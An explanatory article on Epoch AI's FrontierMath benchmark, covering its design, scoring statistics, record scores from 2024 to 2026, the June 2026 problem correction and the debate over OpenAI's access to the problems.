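# Record FrontierMath scores, 2024 to 2026

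## What FrontierMath tests and how a score is produced

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred original problems that measures how well AI models solve advanced mathematics. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, released it on 8 November 2024. Nearly all the problems are secret, and each has an answer that a computer program can check. The best published score rose from under 2% at launch to above 90% in 2026, on a problem set that Epoch corrected in June of that year.

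Over 60 mathematicians, including professors, International Mathematical Olympiad question writers and Fields Medal winners, helped to make the first problems, according to the launch announcement, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024). Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned and funded the work.

Epoch AI wanted a harder test because the existing ones no longer separated the best models. GSM8K consists of school word problems, such as how many pages a man writes in a year if he sends a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. MATH takes its problems from high-school competitions. By late 2024 the top models scored above 90% on both. When several models score that high, a real difference in ability may change their scores by only a point or two, and a few faulty questions can have as large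 an effect. Both sets are also public, so a model may have seen the questions, or near copies of them, in its training data. Epoch warns of this risk for the hardest level of MATH in the notes to its Benchmarking Hub, the website where it posts scores.

Epoch kept the FrontierMath problems unpublished for that reason, and made them much harder. The mathematician who blogs as vEnhance, a co-author of the benchmark, says an olympiad problem needs a fresh idea, but should need no specialist theory and only as much working as can be done with pencil and paper. A FrontierMath problem also needs a fresh idea, but it may require heavy computation and knowledge that few people outside one field have. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, looked at some of the research-level problems for Epoch and had no idea how to solve them. Terence Tao, also a Fields medallist, thought that in the near term only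 a specialist, or a semi-expert with an AI and algebra software, would be able to solve them.

### A sample problem

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* gives five examples with solutions, one from each fifth of the difficulty range. The second easiest, "Orbit counting of matrix tuples", is the simplest to follow without mathematical training.

The problem is to count the different sets of four matrices that meet certain conditions. A matrix is a grid of numbers, here with 1000 rows and 1000 columns, and the order in which two matrices are multiplied usually affects the result. Each matrix multiplied by itself must give the identity matrix, which is the equivalent of the number 1 in ordinary multiplication. Of the six possible pairs, three must give the same product in either order, and the other three must satisfy a more complicated equation. Two sets count as the same if a change of coordinates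 turns one into the other.

The first step in solving the problem is to notice that the matrices follow the same rules as swaps of adjacent objects in a row. A row of five objects has four such swaps, one for each adjacent pair. Doing any swap twice restores the row, just as each matrix times itself gives the identity. Two swaps with no position in common can be done in either order. When two swaps share a position, the order matters, but doing the first and then the second, three times over, restores the row. The tangled equation is this last rule in another form. Each permitted set of four matrices therefore gives a matrix for every one of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects, and multiplying these matrices corresponds to combining the rearrangements. Mathematicians call this a representation of the symmetric group on five objects.

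The rest of the solution is textbook material. Every representation of this group splits into indivisible blocks, which come in seven kinds, of sizes 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The block sizes must add up to 1000, so the remaining task is to count the ways to choose how many blocks of each kind to use. A short program finds that there are 625,243,878,951.

Nearly all the difficulty lies in recognising the five objects. A solver who misses the connection cannot simply count the sets of matrices that satisfy the rules, because there are infinitely many until equivalent ones are grouped together. Guessing is also unlikely to work, because the answer is a twelve-digit number.

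### Why the answers are large numbers

Epoch asks for every answer as an exact whole number or a mathematical object, such as a matrix or a formula, that SymPy, a Python algebra library, can represent. A script then compares the submission with the known solution. Besiroglu and colleagues put the chance of guessing a correct answer without doing the mathematics below 1%, and reviewers check each problem for this. Guessing on 290 problems would therefore yield fewer than three correct answers on average, a score below 1%, compared with 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options.

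The format also means that no human has to read a proof. The mathematician Yang-Hui He, who wrote problems for the hardest part of the benchmark, recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that each answer there had to be a single exact number of at least about 20 digits. He notes that experts take so long to check proofs that a project relying on such checks works in batches of ten problems, whereas FrontierMath has hundreds.

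The drawback is that a correct answer earns the point however the model got it. Not every answer is a huge number (one of the five public samples has the answer 9811), and even a huge number doesn't rule out a good shortcut. On one problem in the launch test, a few simple simulations were enough to produce an accurate guess. Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* quotes remarks from around the turn of 2025 by Elliot Glazer, a mathematician at Epoch. Models had solved only a few hardest-tier problems by then, and he thought they had solved most of those through heuristic shortcuts rather than real understanding. He was judging early models with very low scores, so his view may not apply to later ones.

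### The four tiers

Epoch sorts the problems into four tiers of difficulty. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes Tier 1 as roughly undergraduate level, Tier 2 as graduate level and Tier 3 as research level. These three tiers make up 20%, 40% and 40% of the base set of 300 problems. (An earlier version of the set was split 25%, 50% and 25%, and older accounts still give those figures.) Tier 4 is an expansion of 50 exceptionally difficult problems that Epoch added in mid-2025, after flying about thirty mathematicians to Berkeley that May to write them. One public Tier 4 sample, by the number theorist Ken Ono, has an answer of about seventy digits, and by He's account even mathematicians cannot understand the question unless they know analytic and algebraic number theory.

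The tier labels are imprecise. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, a later summary, describes the top of the base set as exploratory work suitable for an advanced graduate student, and counts only Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. According to Glazer's account, as reported by Second Thoughts, the tiers are based on three separate ratings: how much background a problem needs, how many hours an expert would take to find the key ideas, and how many more hours to carry them out. A problem can therefore be rated hard because it is obscure or long, even if it needs little invention. AI models know a great deal of mathematics and compute quickly, so a high-tier problem may not be as hard for them as it is for a human.

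Other mathematicians reviewed each problem before Epoch accepted it. A second review of a random sample at launch found errors in about 1 problem in 20. The 2026 correction showed that this estimate was much too low.

### The launch evaluation

Epoch tested six models for the paper that accompanied the launch. Each had a Python environment, where it could run code, read the result and try again, and what Besiroglu and colleagues describe as ample thinking time. None reached 2%. Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills* gives rounded scores of 2% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1% for OpenAI's o1-preview, o1-mini and GPT-4o, and zero for xAI's Grok-2 Beta. A chart in The Decoder's *AI benchmark FrontierMath exposes the relativity of measuring artificial intelligence* shows 98.3% of the problems unsolved,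 so the best model must have solved about 1.7%.

Live Science reported that the researchers warned against ranking the models by these scores, because when they are this low, one more correct answer can change the order. The scores do support the rougher conclusion that the best public models of 2024 could solve almost none of the problems, even with access to a computer.

Epoch has since changed its testing code. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes the Hub procedure as different from the code behind the paper's preliminary results. The launch test also used an October 2024 version of the problem set, while the Hub scores on the original problems use a February 2025 version. The figure of under 2% is adequate as a starting point for a rise of many tens of points, but subtracting it from a later score does not give an exact gain.

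### A standard run on the Benchmarking Hub

Epoch bases its Hub scores only on the private problems. The original set, v1, had 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and 48 in Tier 4, after Epoch published ten from Tiers 1–3 and two from Tier 4 as samples. Epoch runs each problem through the same steps in Inspect, a software framework for evaluating AI models, and leaves each model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, at the developer's default.

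1. Epoch sends the model a prompt with the problem, the type of answer it expects and the rules. The prompt includes some advice: make a high-level plan first, summarise findings from time to time, and check the answer against the problem's conditions before submitting it.
2. The model reasons in text and may run Python code as often as it likes within its limits. Each piece of code can run for 30 seconds on ordinary hardware, and the model sees only what the code prints. Nothing carries over from one piece of code to the next, so the model has to define its variables again each time. Eight mathematical libraries are available, including SymPy and one for finite fields. The prompt offers no web search.
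3. The model has a budget of 1,000,000 tokens, the word pieces in which AI models read and write; until November 2025 the budget was a tenth of that. Input and output both count. At 660,000 tokens the model must submit an answer in its next message, and at the full million the conversation ends whether or not it has done so.
4. To submit, the model writes a Python function named `answer` that takes no input and returns the result. The function, too, may run for 30 seconds.
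5. A correct answer scores one point. A wrong answer scores zero, and so does a missing one.

Because the model submits a function, it doesn't have to write out long numbers. For example, the easiest public sample problem asks for the number of points on a certain curve, and the answer is 5¹⁸ + 6·5⁹ + 1. The function can return that expression, and Python computes the 13-digit number. Epoch also asks the model to explain its reasoning before it submits, but the explanation doesn't affect the score.

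The score is the share of problems marked correct. Technical failures can lower it a little. When Epoch tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon after its release, 3 of the 48 Tier 4 problems still had connection errors after at least ten retries each, and Epoch marked them wrong. The model scored 19%, or nine problems, and could have reached 25% if it had solved those three. Outsiders can read full transcripts only for the public samples, so they depend on Epoch's grading for the private problems.

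Epoch kept the same prompt and limits for v2, the corrected set, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* shows.

### How precise a score is

A model's score on the 290 problems would have been somewhat higher or lower if the mathematicians had written different problems of the same kind, or if the model's random sampling had turned out differently. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. It is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the score as a fraction and *n* is the number of problems.

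Take a model that scores 29% on the 290 private problems of Tiers 1–3. Multiplying 0.29 by 0.71 gives 0.2059, dividing by 290 gives 0.00071, and the square root of that is 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points. For a model that scores 31% on the 48 private problems of Tier 4, 0.31 times 0.69 is 0.2139, a forty-eighth of that is 0.0045, and the square root is 0.067, or 6.7 points. With a sixth as many problems, the error is about two and a half times as large. It also depends on the score itself, and peaks at 50%:

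| Score | Standard error on 290 problems | Standard error on 48 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8 points | 2.0 points |
| 10% | 1.8 points | 4.3 points |
| 30% | 2.7 points | 6.6 points |
| 50% | 2.9 points | 7.2 points |
| 90% | 1.8 points | 4.3 points |

Epoch AI publishes error bars of this size, such as 38% plus or minus 3 on the base set and 19% plus or minus 6 on Tier 4 for Gemini 3 Pro. The bars extend one standard error in each direction, so the underlying rate would lie outside them about one time in three even if chance were the only source of error. For a score of exactly 0% or 100%, the formula wrongly gives an error of zero. For example, a model that would solve 93% of such problems in the long run has about a 1 in 20 chance of solving all 41 private Tier 4 problems in v2.

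The gap between two models' scores includes the error in both. If each model scores near 29% on the base set, the standard error of the gap is about 3.8 points, and a lead must be about twice that, 7 or 8 points, before it is unlikely to be due to luck. On Tier 4, at scores near 31%, the lead must be about 19 points, or nine problems. These thresholds are somewhat too strict because both models face the same problems and tend to fail on the same hard ones, so a problem-by-problem comparison can detect a smaller difference. But a one-problem lead on Tier 4, which shows up as 2 points, is almost no evidence of which model is better.

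Two tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro show how results can vary between runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved six problems in a run through its web application and six in a run through Epoch's usual software, for a total of eight different problems. The web application also had a search tool, which may explain some of the difference.

A record is also the highest of many scores, so the model that holds it is more likely than the others to have had a lucky run. When a new model beats the old record by a point or two, a second test could easily reverse their order. But a rise from 2% to 29% on the base set is nearly ten times its standard error, which is too large to be explained by chance.

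## The records in Epoch AI's evaluations

Epoch published records on two versions of the benchmark. On the original problems (v1), the best score on Tiers 1–3 rose from under 2% in November 2024 to 50% in March 2026. Epoch then corrected or removed 42% of the problems, and scores on the corrected set (v2) started far higher. Besides its standard runs, Epoch did some manual runs, in which staff entered the problems into a web application and graded the answers by hand.

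### Tiers 1–3 on the original problems

| Date | Model | Score | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | under 2% | Launch test |
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google) | 29% | Manual |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 38% | Standard |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 40.7% | Not stated |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 50% | Not stated |

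Scores also rose in the eleven months between the launch test and Deep Think. Epoch AI reports that the June 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10% in a standard run. OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, must have scored below 29%, because Deep Think's 29% was a new record in October. OpenAI had announced a score of 25.2% for its o3 model in December 2024, but it ran that test itself, so the figure is not an Epoch record.

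Google commissioned the Deep Think test, and Epoch kept editorial control. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports that the model solved about half of the problems in Tier 1 and a smaller share in each harder tier. Epoch also compared the results with the problem authors' ratings on a scale of 1 to 5. Deep Think did worse on problems that needed more background knowledge (a correlation of −0.22) or more precise computation (−0.24). The correlation with creativity was only −0.09, which could easily be chance. Epoch concluded that the model had improved mainly in what it knew and how accurately it calculated. However, all three correlations are weak, and some of the reference answers later turned out to be wrong.

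The December entry is the least certain. Garry's List, a blog, gives 40.7% for GPT-5.2 without naming who ran the test. That would be 118 of the 290 private problems, a lead of under three points over Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch had marked ten problems wrong in Gemini's run because of connection errors. At its usual success rate, Gemini would have solved about four of them and reached 39%, so the two models performed about equally well.

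GPT-5.4 Pro has a clearer lead. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that it scored 50%, solving about 145 problems. The gap between it and GPT-5.2 is nine points, a little over twice the gap's standard error.

### Tier 4 on the original problems

| Date | Model | Score | Solved, of 48 | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | o4-mini (OpenAI) | 6% | 3 | Not stated |
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google) | 10% | 5 | Manual |
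| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 13% | 6 | Manual and standard |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 19% | 9 | Standard |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 31% | 15 | Manual |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 38% | 18 | Not stated |

The starting figure comes from Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a prediction market that opened on the day Epoch announced the tier. Several later increases were very small. GPT-5 Pro beat Deep Think by one problem, a difference that Epoch AI called statistically insignificant.

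The largest increase in the record score came in January 2026. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that GPT-5.2 Pro kept timing out in the usual software, so staff tested it on the ChatGPT website. The model solved 15 problems, including four that no model had solved before.

Epoch also counts the problems that any model has solved in any run. This total can only go up and depends on how many runs Epoch has made, but one lucky run affects it less than it affects a record. The total was 9 of the 48 problems in October 2025, 17 in January 2026 and 20 in March. The record doubled from 19% at the start of January to 38% in March, while the total rose from 13 to 20. So the record rose partly because one model solved, in a single run, problems that earlier models had solved between them.

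Two higher scores have been reported for v1, but neither is confirmed to come from an Epoch run. A public tracker that otherwise copies Epoch AI's data lists 39.6% (19 problems) for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, with no evaluator recorded. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one fewer. In May, Google reported 48% (23 problems) for its AI co-mathematician, an unreleased research system. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, found no independent evaluation by Epoch and advised readers to treat the number as a claim.

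### The correction of June 2026

Epoch AI at first found only a few errors in FrontierMath. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, it found faults in two Tier 4 problems. In one, the grading code had rejected correct answers, so Epoch only had to regrade the old runs. The other had a wording error, so Epoch corrected the text and reran the problem on every model that had scored above 10% on the tier. Epoch also found a mistake in one of the public sample problems, where the grader had marked several models wrong for correctly answering the question as printed.

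Epoch then had AI help to review the whole benchmark. On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced that this screening had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid, but said it would release new scores only after a thorough human review. The corrected set followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists the changes:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
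|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in v1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share affected | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in v2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Private problems in v2 | 285 | 41 | 326 |

The final share is about eight times the error rate of 1 in 20 that Epoch estimated at launch. Tier 4 lost a much larger proportion of its problems (7 of 50) than the base set did (5 of 300).

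Errors on this scale limited how high a model could score on v1, because a model gets no credit for a correct solution if the official answer is wrong. Up to 128 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 were faulty. If models could get no credit on any of those, the highest possible score would have been 56%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% would mean that it had solved about nine in ten of the sound problems. The real maximum must have been higher, because models could almost certainly still get credit on some faulty problems. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that models had solved 57% of FrontierMath at least once by October 2025, and they surely had not solved every sound problem by then.

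That month, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI drew ten problems at random from those that GPT-5 had failed in every repeated run, and gave it 100 more attempts at each. It solved none of them. He estimated that the share of problems solved by any model would level off below 70%. If about a third of the problems had fatal errors, a model could get credit for correct answers on only about two thirds, which is close to his limit. At the error rate Epoch later found, around four of his ten problems would have been faulty, and probably more, since models keep failing faulty problems. Errors in the answer key therefore probably explain at least part of the limit he estimated.

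### How the correction changed the scores of older models

Epoch ran a selection of older models again on v2. Scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a log of Epoch's posts. The size of the rise varied a great deal:

| Model | Set | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 10% | 25% |
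| GPT-5 | Tiers 1–3 | below 29% | 55% |
| GPT-5 | Tier 4 | below 10% | 22% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4 | 15% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | Tier 4 | 40% (Pro version) | about 75% |

The v2 scores for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, a page that compares the model with its rivals. GPT-5's score of 55% is about 157 of 285 problems, at least 70 more than it solved on v1. Not all of that increase is due to the corrections, because both models also had a larger token budget on v2 than in their original tests.

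GPT-5 Pro gained little on Tier 4. It solved eight problems on v2, up from seven on v1 (including one that Epoch credited to it in January). Removing seven problems from the total would alone have raised its score from 15% to 17%. The corrected problems are still research-level, and a correction raises a model's score only if the model can solve the corrected problem.

GPT-5.5 gained far more. The table probably understates its rise, because the v1 figure is for the Pro version, which uses more computation on each problem than the ordinary version. For v2, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives about 75%. A model that solved 19 of the old problems, then solved all 12 corrected ones and did no better on the rest, would have 31 of 41, or 76%. The corrections alone could therefore explain GPT-5.5's rise, but only if it could solve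 practically every problem that Epoch had corrected.

The faulty problems lowered the scores of strong models more than those of weak ones, so v1 understated the gap between the models of 2025 and those of spring 2026.

### Records on the corrected problems

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, three days before v2 came out. Running on Epoch's standard software at its highest reasoning effort, the model scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. As recently as early 2026, according to The Decoder, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on Tier 4.

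The Tier 4 record rose twice more within four months:

| Date | Model | Score | Solved, of 41 | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 88% | 36 | Standard |
| Early September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.6% | 40 | Standard |
| Late September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 100% | 41 | Standard |

The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol second on Tier 4 in July, with 83%, or 34 problems, so it does not belong in this list.

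OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a score of 97.6% for that model, and the tracker's copy of Epoch's data has the same figure for a run that Epoch started on 30 August. Epoch AI shows 100% as the best result on Tier 4 but doesn't name the model. The tracker attributes that score to GPT-6.1 Sol, in a run that began on 29 September. Models have therefore solved every private Tier 4 problem at least once.

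Epoch tests some models at several levels of reasoning effort, and the tracker keeps each model's best result, so luck may have slightly raised the highest of these scores.

Tier 4 can no longer reliably rank the leading models. Six of them had solved about 88% or more of its problems by the end of September: GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (95%), OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol (90%), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 (88% each). Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 is four problems, less than twice the standard error of the gap. The tier still separates other models quite well. In the same Epoch AI data, Google's Gemini 4 Argon solved 78%, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max 46%, Moonshot's Kimi K3 39%, Mistral Large 4 27% and xAI's Grok 4.7 17%.

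### The pace within each version

A chart that runs straight from v1 to v2 has a huge jump in the spring of 2026. On Tiers 1–3 the record goes from 50% in March to 87% in June, and on Tier 4 from 38% to 88%. Most of that jump comes from the change of problem set. The pace within each version can be worked out separately, using the v2 scores of GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, as a starting point for the corrected set:

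| Set | From | To | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, v1 only | under 2%, November 2024 | 50%, March 2026 | 3 |
| Tiers 1–3, v2 only | 55%, August 2025 | 87%, June 2026 | 3 |
| Tiers 1–3, v1 joined to v2 | 50%, March 2026 | 87%, June 2026 | 12 |
| Tier 4, v1 only | 6%, mid-2025 | 38%, March 2026 | 4 |
| Tier 4, v2 only | 22%, August 2025 | 88%, June 2026 | 7 |
| Tier 4, v1 joined to v2 | 38%, March 2026 | 88%, June 2026 | 16 |

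On Tiers 1–3, the joined figure is about four times the pace within either version. The jump can be roughly divided between the corrections and actual progress. If scores on v2 rose evenly between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, the best model of March 2026 would have scored about 77% on the corrected Tiers 1–3, compared with 50% before the corrections. The corrections would then account for 27 of the 37 points, and progress between March and June for the other 10. The same calculation for Tier 4 gives about 67% in March, so the corrections account for 29 of the 50 points and progress for 21. These splits assume even growth and could be off by several points.

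The averages also obscure changes in pace. On v1, the Tiers 1–3 record rose by about 2.5 points a month up to October 2025 and about 4 a month from then to March 2026, even though faulty problems were by then limiting the best models' scores. The Tier 4 record rose faster on v2 than on v1 over much the same period, as expected if errors had lowered the later v1 scores. After June 2026, the Tier 4 record rose by only about 3 points a month, but Claude Fable 5 had left only five problems unsolved.

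## How access and test conditions affect the scores

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and is the only developer that can see most of its problems. It has also published scores from its own tests that are two to three times as high as Epoch's for models of the same name. Epoch's own tests have also varied in token budgets, tools and grading rules.

### What OpenAI owns and can see

OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems in the base set. Epoch AI said in January 2025 that its contract with OpenAI lets it test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but requires OpenAI's written permission before it shows the questions or answers to anyone else. OpenAI also commissioned a harder set, which became Tier 4. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had paid for an earlier pilot.

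In March 2026 Epoch AI gave the exact division of the private problems in v1:

| | Private problems | OpenAI has statement and solution | OpenAI has statement only | OpenAI has neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 237 | 53 | 0 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 0 | 20 |

These figures are close to Epoch AI's January 2025 plan to give OpenAI the statements of 50 base problems without the solutions. The final number was 53. Elsewhere, Epoch AI says that OpenAI has the solutions to 247 and 30 problems, but those totals include the twelve public samples.

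The Tier 4 holdout is the better safeguard, because OpenAI has the wording of every held-out problem in Tiers 1–3 and its staff could in principle work out the answers. Even Tier 4 problems aren't completely secret, since Epoch has to send them to a company's servers to test a model there. As precautions, Epoch set Google's app not to store the Deep Think conversations or use them for training, and it ran a DeepSeek model on another firm's servers.

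### Late disclosure and a verbal agreement

The contract barred Epoch from naming OpenAI publicly without permission. Epoch asked for permission before the November 2024 launch but got it only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI announced o3 and its FrontierMath score. Epoch then thanked OpenAI in a new version of its paper but did not mention that OpenAI had the problems and solutions.

In January 2025, the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* reported that many of the mathematicians had written problems for the benchmark without knowing of OpenAI's role. Fortune (2025) called this "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

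Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied under the post that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder. But the contract already allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, as long as it did not name the company. Epoch had told only some of them. It promised to inform all future contributors before they agreed to take part.

Besiroglu also wrote that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. One commenter urged Epoch to get this in writing, and offered to bet at even odds that OpenAI would refuse. A mathematician who had contributed problems doubted that a written promise would help much, because outsiders could hardly check it and companies often train on data without noticing.

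Others thought that a ban on training on the problems did not address the main risk. OpenAI could still test many small experimental models on them and keep whichever training methods produced the best scores. A company that had to send each finished model to Epoch could do this far less often.

Besiroglu's reply mentioned a held-out set that OpenAI had not seen, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing it. Glazer personally believed that OpenAI's score was legitimate and that the company had no incentive to lie about it, but he said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had run its own test.

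### Scores on the held-out problems

If OpenAI's models had learned the answers to the problems that OpenAI can see, they should do better on those than on the rest. Epoch has published this comparison for three models. The last column, calculated from Epoch's counts using Fisher's exact test, gives the probability of a gap at least this wide, in either direction, if the two groups were equally hard for the model.

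| Model | Tiers | Solved, OpenAI has solution | Solved, held out | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) | about 20% |

All three models did better on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could not see. Epoch AI found no evidence of over-fitting in the GPT-5.2 Pro result, and it called neither of the GPT-5.4 Pro gaps statistically significant. The three Tier 4 rows are not independent, because the models tend to solve the same problems.

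GPT-5.4 Pro solved seven of the 28 problems whose answers were visible. A model that had memorised those answers would have solved nearly all 28, so these results rule out wholesale memorisation.

A smaller advantage is harder to rule out. The Tier 4 gaps are wide enough to suggest that the held-out problems are easier, or that fewer of them had faulty answers. If so, OpenAI's models could have benefited somewhat from OpenAI's access to the visible problems and still scored lower on them. Comparing a Google or Anthropic model's scores on the two groups would provide a control, since its developer had seen neither group, but Epoch's announcements of these records don't include that comparison.

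On Tiers 1–3 the gap is reversed, with GPT-5.4 Pro scoring higher on the visible problems, but 53 problems are too few to measure the difference well. The 95% range for its advantage is about −4 to +25 points, so it may have had no advantage or one large enough to matter. On the problems whose solutions OpenAI does not hold, the model still scored 42%, compared with under 2% for the best model at launch.

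None of these comparisons can show whether OpenAI used the problems indirectly, a concern the LessWrong commenters raised. If OpenAI used FrontierMath scores to choose its training methods, its models would probably also improve on the held-out problems, which are of the same kind.

For v2, Epoch AI states that OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, without giving a breakdown of scores. The correction nevertheless provides some evidence of its own. GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and Epoch corrected the problems in 2026, so OpenAI cannot have trained that model on the new answers. GPT-5 still solved about 70 more problems in Tiers 1–3 after the correction than before it. A model that had memorised the old answer key would have lost points wherever Epoch changed an answer. (The argument is weaker where Epoch changed only the wording, since the old answer may still stand.)

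The latest Tier 4 scores leave almost no room for a gap between the held-out problems and the rest. Epoch removed seven problems from the tier, so at least 13 of the 20 held-out problems remain, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved every private problem in the tier. Developers also didn't need access to the problems to set a record. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same software.

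### OpenAI's scores for o3 and o3-mini

OpenAI's access to the problems also lets it run its own tests. Its two best-known results are far above Epoch's:

| Model | OpenAI's score | Epoch's score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 25% (December 2024) | 10% (April 2025) |
| o3-mini, high effort | 32% (January 2025) | 11% (by March 2025) |

OpenAI (2025) called the o3-mini figure provisional. It was for first attempts, with a prompt to use a Python tool.

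Part of the explanation for o3 is probably that OpenAI and Epoch tested different versions of the model. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) points out that OpenAI tested a pre-release version in December; Epoch tested the public version. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI, quoted by Candid.Technology, said the company had changed the released model to reduce its cost and make it more useful in general. This explanation is less convincing for o3-mini, because OpenAI published the 32% score on the day it released the model.

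OpenAI also appears to have used much more computing power. ARC Prize, which runs a different benchmark, tested the December version of o3 with close to the maximum resources. The model scored 76% on that benchmark at a low compute setting and 88% without the limit. For FrontierMath, the best evidence is Glazer's comment on another LessWrong post, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. He had the reasoning traces from the high-scoring o3-mini run and described them as extremely long. The model used the extra length to question its reasoning, correct errors and backtrack until it found a solution it was confident in, which would be largely unnecessary if it were merely recalling an answer.

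Glazer added that OpenAI had announced two scores for each model, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Epoch's results are close to the lower scores. Glazer was fairly sure that the public had no way to get the higher performance from the models.

The scaffold, the software around the model, may also have contributed to the gap. OpenAI might have combined several attempts by majority vote, or used a better system of prompts and tools. Python alone cannot explain the gap, because Epoch AI's scaffold offers it too. Epoch AI lists a more powerful scaffold among the possible causes, but it took no part in OpenAI's tests and doesn't know the details.

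The last possible explanation for the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch's scores is that they used different problems. OpenAI may have used the November 2024 version of the benchmark, which had 180 problems, while Epoch used 290 from February 2025. This difference can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. Even if all 180 were also in the larger set and o3 could solve none of the other 110, it would score 16%, still well above Epoch's 10%. For o3-mini, the same calculation gives 20%, compared with Epoch's 11%.

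Both gaps are probably due in large part to more computing power, and the o3 gap probably also to the change of model. OpenAI's higher figures show how well its models could score in its internal tests.

### Token budgets and reasoning effort

Epoch also changed its own test conditions. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, from the summer of 2025, notes that more models were hitting the limit of 100,000 tokens per problem. Epoch raised the limit tenfold that November, then reran a selection of recent models.

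The effect on GPT-5 was modest. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Greg Burnham reports that the model scored 25% with the old budget and 29% with ten times as much. It had run over the old limit on only 3% of the problems, or about nine. Solving all nine would have added only three points, so at least some of the four-point gain was probably luck, unless the higher limit in the prompt also led the model to work longer on other problems.

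Judging by the test, about four points of GPT-5's rise to 55% on v2 came from the larger budget, and most of the rest probably came from the corrected problems.

Burnham had meant to run GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, but a bug in Epoch's software caused it to run at medium. At high effort, with the old budget, the model scored 27%. The two-point difference between the high and medium scores could easily be due to chance, so the error made little difference to the result.

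### Web search and manual runs

Epoch AI allows models to search the web on FrontierMath, reasoning that the problems are not public and that looking up mathematical papers is a fair way to solve them. In 2025, however, its usual scaffold had no search tool, so only some models could search.

OpenAI ran ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web, 16 times on Tiers 1–3, and Epoch AI graded the answers. It averaged 27% per run, slightly less than GPT-5 with the larger token budget, but it solved 14 problems that no other model had solved in any run. Epoch AI thinks search is the likely reason, since some of the problems require adapting obscure results. Search may therefore affect which problems a model can solve more than it affects the total score. GPT-5 Pro's two Tier 4 runs fit this pattern, since it solved the same number of problems with search as without, but not all the same ones.

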